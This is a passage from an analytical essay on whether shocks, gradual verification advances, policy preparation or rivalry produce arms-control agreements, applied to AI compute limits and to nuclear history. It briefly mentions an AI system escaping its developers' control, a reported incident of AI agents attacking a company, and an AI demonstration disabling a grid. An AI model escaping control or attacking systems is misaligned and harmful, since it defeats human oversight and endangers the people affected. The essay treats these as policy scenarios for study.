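They call the first distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how factories make it, where its owners deploy it and how fast they could convert it. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector looking for armed drones in a civilian drone factory would also learn about the country's capacity to build other drones and perhaps valuable trade secrets.

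| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted visits (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspections that states can often accept (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970) |

Nuclear technology shows why the second feature matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so outsiders need to go inside to check its use. But they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but did not mention any wider military risk.

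Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies, which they counted as 29 cases because some changed category over time. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement, the unverified Biological Weapons Convention. The pattern fits their theory, but they coded each feature only as high or low, and just two cases fell into the most favourable category.

Their comparison of two missile negotiations is more informative. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given both superpowers good reason to reduce the danger of nuclear war. In 1964 they discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 they agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think changes in the rockets mattered more. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used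 the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites.

A rival explanation is that the Soviet Union was far behind in missiles in 1964, so a freeze would have locked in an American lead that had largely disappeared by 1972. On either explanation, the agreement depended on changes that took most of a decade and came well after the crisis.

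### What this means for compute

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. The signs that a system has a military purpose may be deep in its code, which governments will not want rivals to inspect if the same technology is used throughout their armed forces and economies. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess, although states would then respond only after the damage is done.

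They left out components such as microprocessors, so their data do not test controls on chips. They say these components would mostly look like dead-zone technologies, because states have had little reason to seek mutual limits on them. States may have more reason to do so now that compute is so important to AI.

A cap on the size of all training runs would also avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would measure how much compute a developer used and not need to decide whether the model was military. Coe and Vaynman mention that in the 1920s and 1930s the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have been much easier to check than a limit on military ones but very costly to the civilian economy. A universal compute cap would likewise give up some useful civilian AI to make violations easier to detect.

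Inspections would still risk revealing too much. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be safer where civilian firms own the sites and have no role in national security. Private companies own many AI data centres, but some of these companies also work for armed forces and intelligence agencies. Safe inspection therefore depends largely on whether engineers can build ways of checking chips that reveal little beyond the amount of compute.

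### What a demonstration can change

Suppose an AI system shuts down part of a power grid in a public test. Data centres would hold the same secrets as before, and inspectors would have no better way to tell what the chips were doing. The test may persuade governments to fund research on inspection, but that research would take time.

It can, however, change what each government stands to gain or lose. In the first version of the example above, the safe maximum is 75%. If the inspected state concludes from the test that a secret programme would be worth 16 instead of 6, compliance requires a detection rate of 80%, and the deal is no longer possible. In the second version, there was no deal. If the test makes both sides more afraid of conflict, so that exploiting the inspections is worth one point less, the safe maximum rises from 50% to about 67% and a deal becomes possible.

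The gradual model is right that a demonstration leaves inspection methods as they were, but a demonstration could still lead to agreement where the two requirements nearly meet. For AI, they may be far apart. Weisiger similarly argues that a crisis in South Asia would give governments an incentive to negotiate over nuclear weapons, but that combining monitoring with security would be technically harder there because the forces are relatively small.

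### Why treaties come in bursts

Between 1987 and 1993, governments concluded major agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe, long-range nuclear weapons and chemical weapons. This cluster looks more like the shock-driven model than gradual formation, from which one might expect a slow, steady series of treaties.

Defenders of the gradual model reply that slow causes can have sudden effects when they cross a threshold. In the first version of the example, a deal needs a detection rate of at least 60%. If satellites start at 30% and improve by five points a year, a deal becomes possible only in the sixth year. Several agreements that rely on the same satellites could become possible at about the same time. Coe and Vaynman suspect that satellite images and the interception of electronic communications help explain why most arms control agreements date from the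 second half of the twentieth century.

Keohane offers another reason for sudden shifts. He borrows a model of business cartels from the economist Oliver Williamson, in which communication and cooperation reinforce each other. A group tends to settle at either a high or a low level of both, and small changes in circumstances don't move it. Reaching the high level takes a much larger improvement in circumstances than staying there does. A supporter of the shock-driven model could say that a shock provides that improvement.

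The threshold reply is also too convenient if historians identify the threshold only after the treaty, so they need evidence from the time. Vaynman and Volpe have some for missiles. In a 1962 estimate, American intelligence analysts described the Soviet missile and space programmes as closely linked, but in a 1971 estimate, before the agreement, they could tell them apart.

The treaties of 1987 to 1993 are harder to explain this way because the end of the Cold War affected every negotiation at once. But it did not produce agreement on everything. Between 1987 and 1989, while the superpowers were working out elaborate inspections for missiles, they also held talks on anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe report that these talks failed because American officials wanted inspections but would not accept the security risks.

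## Two other views: preparation decides, or rivalry decides

The shock-driven and gradual models differ on how much a frightening event contributes to an agreement between rivals. Some other writers think the same event could lead to a treaty or to nothing, depending on what officials and experts had already prepared. Others think a capability demonstration mostly makes rivals compete harder, because it shows them what they could win or lose.

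### Kingdon's three streams

The view that preparation decides owes most to the American political scientist John Kingdon. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he examined why the US government takes up some subjects and ignores others. Kingdon built on an earlier "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, people and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably. A specialist may spend years looking for a problem that fits a solution they already have.

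Kingdon sorted this activity into three streams. The problem stream contains conditions that officials think they should act on, often because of a bad statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop proposals. The politics stream consists of the government and legislature, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide.

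Someone still has to connect the three. Kingdon's term for people who do this is "policy entrepreneurs". They put time, money or reputation into a proposal and push it when a window opens. Hermann Scheer, who campaigned for a renewable energy agency for almost two decades before governments founded one, fits the description.

Governments often can't wait until they notice a problem to work out the options, because attention tends to move to another problem before anyone can develop them from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Specialists may therefore need to have the solution ready beforehand. Many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can use them. A capability demonstration acts mainly on the problem stream and may also change the public mood, but it can't supply a draft treaty.

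Kingdon wrote about policy windows in one government, but a treaty needs windows to be open in several governments at once. If two governments would each consider a deal on AI in one year out of five, at unrelated times, both would consider one in only one year out of twenty-five. A shock that alarmed both could open their windows at the same time, which may be the best reason to think that international rules need shocks more than domestic laws do.

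The windows may not open equally wide in democracies and autocracies. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, review efforts to extend the framework beyond the United States, including to autocracies. Autocratic governments probably respond to fewer problems than democracies do, unless the ruler's survival is at stake, and their experts favour proposals they expect the leader to approve. An AI incident that frightened American voters might therefore have little effect on Chinese policy unless China's leaders saw a threat to their own rule.

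Kingdon also set out to explain only how subjects reach the agenda. Later scholars added a stage in which politicians win over opponents with concessions, package deals and manipulation. Between rivals, this stage would include the bargaining over inspections that has blocked many arms agreements.

### Five conditions for a useful warning shot

In the AI debate, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes extreme future risk believable to governments and the public. One attempt to apply Kingdon's ideas to such events compares the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and the COVID-19 pandemic, and arrives at five conditions that make an international agreement more likely.

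| Condition | What it requires | When an observer could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | A body with the expertise and standing to bring states together and draft rules | Before the event |
| Ready solutions | A technical or legal response that governments can adopt quickly | Before the event |
| Harm across borders | Direct damage to several countries | Soon after the event |
| Clear attribution | Little doubt about what caused the harm | Weeks to years after the event |
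| Political alignment | Governments whose interests favour cooperation | Partly before, but hindsight easily distorts the judgement |

The four cases are well documented, took place at identifiable times and come up often in discussions of AI. They also differ in how much cooperation followed, which is an advantage over the lists of crises that Chesterman and Iaydjiev give, since those contain only successes. But being mentioned often in AI discussions is a poor reason to choose a case, because people tend to remember disasters that changed something. The comparison leaves out other candidates, including the 1973 oil embargo, acid rain and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. The paper acknowledges that its conditions overlap, depend on the politics of the moment and are a rough guide rather than a predictive model.

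Four cases can't show which of five conditions matter. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, and most of them have no case.

The pandemic is also hard to classify. The World Health Organization (WHO) already existed, and the virus harmed almost every country. But researchers still dispute whether it came from an animal or a laboratory, and rich countries put their own citizens first when vaccines were scarce. WHO members nevertheless adopted a binding agreement in 2025, more than three years after deciding to negotiate one. The United States stayed out, and the rules on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens were unfinished. The agreement could count against the list, because it formed without two of the conditions, or it could be the kind of weak agreement one would expect from the list.

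The oil embargo is a fairer test, since it wasn't one of the cases compared. The importers met all five conditions and soon agreed to create the International Energy Agency. Importers and exporters were not politically aligned, and no agreement bound both groups. Anyone using the list therefore has to say beforehand which governments the agreement should include.

### Judging the conditions before the event

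After a shock, a historian can always explain a treaty by finding some institution that helped and some proposal that was ready, or explain the lack of one by saying that politics was unfavourable. Critics of Kingdon's framework have made this complaint for years. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, quote the charge that the framework serves as a "deus ex machina in ex-post argumentation", and propose tests that researchers could apply with evidence from the time.

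Under these tests, the problem stream is ready if an indicator, event or complaint drew policymakers' attention and somebody persuaded them to treat the matter as a problem. Speeches and interviews from the time can show this. The policy stream is ready if at least one proposal is technically feasible, has a tolerable cost, fits prevailing values, and attracts decision-makers' interest. The politics stream is ready if a leading politician, such as the responsible minister, actively supports the proposal and is willing to build a majority for it. Herweg and colleagues also want researchers to study windows that opened but produced nothing.

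The tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. A minister who backs a proposal has usually judged that it might pass, so this sign of readiness is already close to the outcome. Politicians also make mistakes in these judgments. In a study of German labour market reforms that Herweg and colleagues cite, key figures were wrong about the national mood.

An observer could already make much of this assessment for AI. No international organisation has inspectors for AI chips or authority over them. Advocates have drafted a treaty that would cap training compute, but the means of checking compliance are incomplete, and China and the United States are rivals in the technology. An AI failure might also be hard to attribute, since investigators could blame the model, the company that deployed it or somebody who misused it. These conditions suggest that the response would be weak if a warning shot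 happened soon. If the two governments instead adopted a verified cap within a year or two, that would be strong evidence against the view that preparation decides.

Ready solutions may be less essential than the list implies. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argues that governments sometimes act after a shock without a worked-out proposal, using "ad-hoc solutions" such as the precautionary principle. This seems right for domestic policy, where a government can ban something first and work out the details later, but improvising with a rival is much harder. For compute, the easiest improvised measure is probably a tighter export ban, because a government can impose it without anyone else's consent. A lack of prepared international plans could therefore favour unilateral denial over a shared limit.

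### The security dilemma

Preparation may also not help if the shock gives rivals a reason to compete. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which a state that feels unsafe acquires weapons. Its neighbours can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so they arm as well, and the first state ends up no safer. This can happen even if none of them wants a war.

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. Vaynman and Volpe expect military and civilian uses of AI to be hard to distinguish, and a system that broke into well-defended computer networks would suggest that attackers had the advantage. Each government might then speed up its own work in case the other used such a system first, much as Sputnik led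 Americans to spend more on rockets and science. Export controls can have a similar effect. Officials in Washington may regard the chip controls as defensive, while officials in Beijing may see them as an attempt to keep China permanently weaker and as a reason to build up the Chinese chip industry.

The dilemma is even harder to escape if each government also believes that the winner of the race will gain a decisive advantage.

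### Why the cost of disaster can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models such a race. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work at superhuman speed. The leader is the state that deploys first, and the follower is the other. The model uses five quantities:

- *V* is the value of AGI if it works as its developers intend.
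- *I* is what the leader spends to deploy it.
- *π* is the probability that the AGI is safe. It rises with the time spent on safety research, but more and more slowly.
- *D* is the damage that each state suffers if the AGI is unsafe.
- *S* is the follower's share of the value. Tan sets it close to zero, on the assumption that the first state to deploy will dominate the other.

The leader's expected payoff is its share of the value if the AGI is safe, minus the expected damage and the cost of deployment:

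*L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

The follower pays no deployment cost but suffers the same damage:

*F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A state prefers leading to following when *L* is greater than *F*. The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

*L* − *F* = (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*

If the follower's share is below one half, a state will want to deploy first once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*). The size of the disaster doesn't appear in this threshold.

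Suppose, with invented numbers, that *V* is 20, *I* is 10, *π* is 80%, *D* is 100 and *S* is zero. Leading is worth 16 − 20 − 10, or −14, and following is worth −20. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. If *D* rises to 1,000, leading is worth −194 and following is worth −200, so leading is still better by 6.

In the example, a state will race once *V* exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". With *D* at 1,000, the upper end rises to 262.5 while the lower end stays at 12.5, so a worse potential disaster widens the range in which states race at an expected loss. One formula in the paper has the wrong sign for this widening, and the printed condition for the region to exist doesn't follow from the line before it. Neither error affects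 the cancellation. When the follower gets nothing, the region exists if there is any chance of damage.

### What would break the result

The result depends on both states suffering equal damage, deployment being equally likely to be safe whichever state does it, and the winner getting almost all of the prize. The table changes one or two of these quantities at a time and leaves the rest of the example unchanged.

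| Change to the example | Leading | Following | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14 | −20 | Lead |
| Damage rises to 1,000 for both | −194 | −200 | Lead |
| Damage to the follower is only 60 | −14 | −12 | Follow |
| The follower receives 40% of the value | −20.4 | −13.6 | Follow |
| The leader owes a further 200 if the AGI is unsafe | −54 | −20 | Follow |
| The chance of safety falls to 40% for both | −62 | −60 | Follow |
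| The rival's AGI would be safe with a chance of only 70% | −14 | −30 | Lead |
| The rival's chance is 70% and damage rises to 1,000 | −194 | −300 | Lead |

Tan proposes two of these changes as policies. Under a windfall clause, the winner would share the gains from AGI. In the example, the follower needs a 40% share to delay deployment until deploying benefits the two states combined, and almost 49% if the damage is 1,000. Under private liability, a state would deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the model, the liability must be twice *D* because both states suffer the damage, and Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. The calculation also assumes that the leader pays only if the AGI proves unsafe, but the proposed penalty applies to any uncertified deployment, so the figure only roughly fits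 the policy.

No authority can impose either policy on the United States and China. The two countries would have to agree to it themselves, so each policy requires much of the cooperation it is supposed to produce.

The paper's abstract predicts that warning shots will fail to slow the race, but the main text allows for an effect if the event leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance through liability or prize-sharing. The model treats a warning shot as news about *D*, but an event could also change what governments believe about *π*. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and no one could explain why, governments might conclude that the winner would probably not control the prize either. In the example, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of safety falls below 50%. A devastating cyberattack that an AI system carried out exactly as its operators intended could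 instead leave *π* unchanged and raise *V*, making the race more attractive.

A warning shot can also speed up the race if each government trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. In the last two rows of the table, where the rival's AGI is less likely to be safe, a tenfold increase in potential damage raises the advantage of leading from 16 to 106. Tan finds similar reasoning in the AI industry, where executives have justified racing by saying that a less careful competitor might otherwise win.

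The comparison of *L* with *F* also assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. Suppose instead that a state thinks its rival will deploy with probability *r* if the state waits, and that both get zero if neither deploys. In the original example, waiting is worth −20*r*, so leading, at −14, is better only when *r* is above 70%. If the damage is 1,000, *r* must be above 97%. The size of the disaster now matters a great deal, except to a government that is almost certain its rival will deploy anyway.

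This may explain why a similar model gives the opposite result. In 2025, Tan, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that both sides can settle on restraint when the harm from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that rivals now accelerate by default. That may be true of the AI race in 2026, but the claim is about what each government expects of the other, which can change.

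Monitoring compute could help change them. If it showed that a rival was years from deployment, the leader could spend longer on safety. But Tan warns that monitoring could have the opposite effect near the end of the race, because a state that learned it was about to lose might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

### The AI warning-shot debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the most advanced AI development, expect any warning to be ambiguous. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy first attempt that gave people time to stop it, so a disaster that humanity survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People could draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for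 example, AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they must "rush ahead" with a system to defend against pandemics.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts had warned about accidents in laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to study them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that such an accident had killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest work. In August 2025 they found that this work was continuing with almost no global coordination, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Uncertainty about the origin of the virus probably explains part of this failure, so the precedent is weaker evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster with a known cause.

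Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example that points the other way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some US officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the opportunity to do so, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. They think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were ready beforehand. The Iraq case suggests that prepared officials can sometimes act without clear attribution. It also shows that preparation helps anyone with a plan, including people who would use an AI disaster to justify a faster race.

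Supporters of planning for a warning shot accept much of this but think an incident would make their task easier. *Preparing for a warning shot* observes that governments are bad at regulating hypothetical risks. After an incident, governments would be asked to respond to a failure that has already happened rather than to act on a forecast. Pauses and mandatory oversight, which look politically impossible today, might then become open to discussion.

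*Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that it does not take a catastrophe to make politicians act on AI. In other fields, they could usually wait for a disaster because their own lives were not at risk. Uncontrolled AI would threaten them too, so once they understood this, they should treat it as seriously as a possible war. Public statements and less harmful events could be enough to get their attention. The post's examples include the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before any had exploded.

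In Tan's model, however, leaders may know that a disaster would kill them and still race, because they expect their rival to race anyway. The nuclear comparison has the same difficulty. The post itself notes that after 1945 both superpowers claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. They never settled questions such as who would give up what first and who would check.

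A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests describing a possible AI demonstration to politicians and military officers in advance and asking them to agree that, if it succeeded, "something needed to be done". Firm commitments would be better still. Prior agreement could make the event harder to explain away, but "something" could as easily mean a crash programme as a limit on compute. A promise would be more useful if it named the response, such as admitting inspectors to the largest data centres. Both governments would have to make it, and they might find that easier before the demonstration, while neither knew which of them would be ahead.

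## What each view predicts after a public demonstration

Suppose an American laboratory invites journalists and foreign engineers to watch an AI system disable a full-scale copy of a well-defended power grid. The test harms nobody, and no expert seriously doubts the result. Supporters of each of the four views would predict a different response from governments, but these predictions can test the views only if supporters state them before the event.

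The table gives a bold version of each view, because cautious versions rule out very few outcomes. None of the scholars has forecast what would follow such a test, so the entries are inferences from their arguments. The entries also assume the level of preparation in late 2026, when no international body can inspect AI chips.

| | Shock-driven | Gradual | Preparation decides | Rivalry decides | Agreement |
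|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Form after one month** | Joint statements, first domestic rules | The same | The same | The same, perhaps with tighter denial | Almost complete |
| **Form after one year** | A binding shared limit, signed or close | Domestic rules, a communication channel at most | Whatever was ready, so mostly domestic rules and tighter denial | Tighter denial and larger national AI programmes | Three of the four expect no shared limit |
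| **Form after five years** | A shared limit, perhaps with verification | A shared limit only if inspection methods have matured | Little change unless a new window has opened | Denial, with a supplier regime among allies | Little |
| **Speed** | Most change comes within two years | Depends on bargaining and inspection methods, not the date of the test | Fast if a plan is ready, otherwise very slow | Fast for denial, never for shared limits | Partial |
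| **Who joins** | The United States and China, then others | States used to working together, with rivals joining late | Governments whose policy windows opened together | The allies of one side | Little |
| **What the rules cover** | Attacks on grids and systems capable of them | What inspectors can check, such as the size of training runs | Whatever the available plan covered | The rival's access to chips | Partial |
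| **What survives** | The original rules, with few changes | Procedures that governments keep revising | Whatever governments adopted while the window was open | Denial, while channels lapse | Some rules survive on every view |

An emergency summit in the first month would be poor evidence for any of the views, because governments can draft a statement of concern in days. Tighter chip controls within a year would be only slightly better evidence. They would fit the rivalry view, but denying others access to chips is also the easiest measure to improvise when no international plan is ready, and the gradual model doesn't rule it out.

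If the United States and China agreed to a binding limit within a year of the demonstration, with no draft prepared beforehand, that would strongly favour the shock-driven model. An agreement in the fourth year, soon after engineers had found a safe way to check chips and without any new incident, would favour the gradual model. If that agreement came only after another alarming test, the view that preparation decides the outcome would explain it better. The rivalry view would gain most if both governments had a finished treaty and reliable inspection methods and still chose to race.

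### Counting the shocks that led nowhere

Historians can't stage the grid test, so they have to use past cases, which are easy to choose badly. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) showed that studying only cases with the outcome to be explained can mislead researchers. Many scholars had concluded that tight government control of labour helped growth, after seeing the two together in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. Geddes scored a much larger group of developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression. Differences in repression accounted for only about 7% of the differences in growth between 1960 and 1982, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

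Another of Geddes's examples is closer to the question of shocks. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that pressure from foreign powers contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at Latin American countries that had the social conditions Skocpol thought necessary. She counted a country as severely threatened if it had lost a war and had also been invaded or lost territory. Of the eight such defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution within twenty years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

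The countries were not a random sample, and Skocpol had meant to count milder threats too. But Geddes points out that any definition loose enough to include Mexico and Nicaragua would add dozens of threatened years in which no revolution happened. Similarly, someone who counts every alarming AI research paper as a shock will find one before almost any agreement, but will also have to count hundreds that led to no agreement.

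A fair test therefore needs all four combinations of shock and outcome. This table uses **invented numbers for illustration**, and each case is a five-year period in the history of a dangerous technology.

| | Regime formed | No regime formed | Share with a regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shock** | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| **No shock** | 16 | 144 | 10% |

In this example a shock triples the chance of a regime, as Young's hypothesis would suggest, although 70% of shocks produce no regime and most regimes form without a shock. If 48 of the 160 periods without a shock had produced a regime, the share would be 30% in both rows and shocks would make no difference, even though the same twelve regimes would still have followed shocks.

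Even a complete table would not show whether demonstrations cause regimes. Rapid progress in a technology could produce both a frightening demonstration and a reason to negotiate, so regimes would tend to follow demonstrations without being caused by them. Researchers also have to agree on what to count. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that debates about bias often get stuck on how to define the outcome and which cases to compare. For example, if the Bletchley Declaration counts as a regime, the release of ChatGPT moves from the failures to the successes.

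Geddes also warns against ending a study at an unrepresentative moment. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after the rate had fallen from 33% to 5% and then risen to 10%. He suggested that competing groups would learn to restrain their demands, but Chile had hyperinflation in the 1970s. A study of AI institutions that ended with the founding of the British and American safety institutes in 2023 would have missed their later renaming.

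### How much one case should count

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one view over another. It is the probability of the evidence if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a binding limit between the United States and China within a year of the grid test is 20% if the shock-driven model is right and 4% if the gradual model is right. If the limit appears, the likelihood ratio is 20 / 4, or 5, so someone who began with even odds should move to 5 to 1 in favour of the shock-driven model, a probability of about 83%.

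If no limit appears, the likelihood ratio is 80 / 96, or about 0.83, and the probability of the shock-driven model falls only from 50% to 45%. A supporter of the model can reasonably keep their view after one such failure. But nine independent failures would lower the odds from even to about 1 to 5, enough to cancel one success. Anyone who counts only successes will therefore become far too confident in the model. Both models make the emergency summit almost certain, so its ratio is about 1 and it should not change anyone's mind.

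*Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a guide to using such calculations in case studies, cautions that researchers cannot specify these probabilities unambiguously, but it presents the method as a way to locate disagreements. A critic of the example might accept the 20% probability under the shock-driven model but put the probability under the gradual model at 10%, because talks were already going well. The ratio would then be 2, and the two sides would know that they disagreed about the talks.

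### Three checks for a single case

**Were talks already under way?** The shock may have changed only the date of signing if negotiators had already settled most of the text. Historians can check this by comparing drafts from before and after it. They also need to know whether the talks were making progress. A negotiation that had been stuck for years and restarted a week after the grid test would support Young's idea that shocks break deadlocks, even though the talks began before the test.

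**Do the rules address what the shock revealed?** A ban on using AI against civilian grids would closely match what the test revealed. A cap on training compute would match it more loosely, since it would slow the development of such systems along with many harmless ones. A new ban on chip sales to China would hardly match it, because the system in the example is American. A poor match suggests that officials used the test to advance a plan they already had, which would favour the view that preparation decides the outcome or the view that rivalry does.

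**Do records show negotiators citing the shock?** Speeches are weak evidence because a leader may use a frightening event to sell a treaty they already wanted. Minutes and internal memos are better, especially if they show an official dropping an objection because of the event. A delegation that never mentions the test may still have been influenced by it, since admitting fear in front of a rival would weaken its bargaining position. Governments keep many of these papers closed for decades, so evidence about recent AI events comes mostly from interviews and leaks.

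Even if a case passes all three checks, the regime might still have formed a few years later without the shock. The checks can make that less plausible, but only comparison with similar cases that had no shock can show how often regimes form without one.

### Do bursts in policy show that shocks matter?

Some researchers look for sudden change in large datasets. In *The calm before the storm*, Joly and Richter (2022) reasoned that if governments adjusted their foreign policies in proportion to events, the sizes of yearly changes would form a bell curve. If governments resist change until they no longer can, there should be many tiny changes, a few huge ones and not much in between. They measured the shape of the distribution with L-kurtosis, which is about 0.123 for a bell curve and cannot exceed 1.

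For 23 rich countries between 1995 and 2015, Joly and Richter found average scores of 0.753 for foreign aid and 0.523 for trade. Changes in American and European troop deployments were distributed similarly. International organisations seem to follow the same pattern. In *Policy punctuations in global governance*, Lundgren, Sommerer and Tallberg found high kurtosis in the policy output of all five organisations they examined from 1980 to 2015. Joly and Richter also cite a 2018 article by Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg for the same mix of many small changes and occasional large ones in international policy-making.

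Despite this apparent support, one detail of the aid figures counts against the shock-driven model. Humanitarian aid responds directly to wars and disasters, while governments plan most other development aid years ahead. If outside shocks were the main cause of bursts, humanitarian aid should be more erratic than planned aid. Instead, planned aid was more erratic, with an average score of 0.868 compared with 0.731 for humanitarian aid, and it had the higher score in 17 of the 23 countries.

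Joly and Richter had predicted this. They attribute the bursts to friction, their term for resistance to change within and between governments, and expect it to be stronger for policies that governments plan and control. They also argue that large changes can happen without a shock, when officials or diplomats win over enough powerful states. The gradual model also allows for bursts when slow improvements cross a threshold, so the burst pattern alone barely favors either model (likelihood ratio close to 1).

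The scores probably exaggerate how abrupt the changes were. Joly and Richter set no minimum size for aid flows, and a small aid programme can grow by thousands of per cent in a year. They acknowledge that this choice raises the scores. Aid budgets are also very different from arms control, where a rival has to agree to the change.

### Shocks also end organisations

The best long-run data on shocks are about how organisations end. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations*, tracked 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2006. By 2016, 216 had ended, and she found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause.

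Organisations ended at a rate of 35% per decade in 1914–23, 22% in 1929–38, 27% in 1939–49 and 18% in 1989–98. The rate was only 3% in 1900–13 and between 6% and 8% from 1968 to 1988. The early 1950s are an exception, because the rate was 19% even though the balance of power among the major states was fairly stable. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that the history broadly fits punctuated equilibrium, but adds that some organisations grew stronger from one crisis to the next, which the overall pattern doesn't show.

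The shocks Eilstrup-Sangiovanni considers are world wars, the Great Depression, decolonisation and the end of the Cold War, all far larger than a laboratory test. She tracks when organisations were founded and when they ended, but tries to explain only why they ended, so her results do not show whether shocks lead to new regimes. The results are mainly about what survives once attention fades. Krasner expected the winners of a crisis to set up arrangements that last, yet about two-fifths of the organisations she studied no longer exist. She thinks scholars have overestimated how robust institutions are because they prefer to study survivors such as NATO.

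An agency founded after the grid test to inspect AI chips would have several traits that she associates with early death. It would be new, it might have few members, and it would deal with security. Security organisations have been more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as those that set standards for measurement or post. Between 1939 and 1949, 55% of organisations less than ten years old ended, compared with 30% of all organisations. In 1989–98, however, young organisations ended less often than average, at 10% compared with 18%.

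The founders could perhaps improve the agency's chances by giving it its own income. The Bank for International Settlements survived the Second World War partly because it did not depend on governments for money, and the International Bureau of Education issued postage stamps to fund its wartime work. A fee on every advanced chip might protect an AI inspectorate from a government that wanted to withhold funding, but it would not stop a powerful member that wanted to abolish the inspectorate. Germany declared the European Commission for the Danube dissolved in 1940 even though the commission collected its own tolls.

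## Nuclear weapons and rockets, 1945 to 1968

Nuclear weapons and long-range rockets gave governments the most dramatic capability demonstrations of the twentieth century, but the treaties that followed only partly fit the shock-driven model. By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to treaties on nuclear testing, weapons in space and the spread of nuclear weapons. The first came eighteen years after Hiroshima, and diplomats had often been arguing over the terms of these treaties since before the events usually credited with producing them.

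### Hiroshima and the first plan for control

A few people considered international control of the bomb before it was built. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years and suggested international inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that most early proposals lacked detail and contained little analysis of how the Soviet Union would respond.

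The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 quickly turned these ideas into diplomacy. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to a reference article from EBSCO, the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 in its first resolution, "to deal with the problems raised by the discovery of atomic energy". The American and Soviet governments had held no talks on the bomb before Hiroshima, and the commission's mandate covered what the bombing had revealed. The commission was only a place to talk, so it counts as a communication channel on the common scale. Still, it shows that a demonstration can get rivals talking within six months. The bombing was not the only cause, however. Zaidi and Dafoe think a catastrophic war had made people readier for radical schemes, and governments were founding new international bodies anyway.

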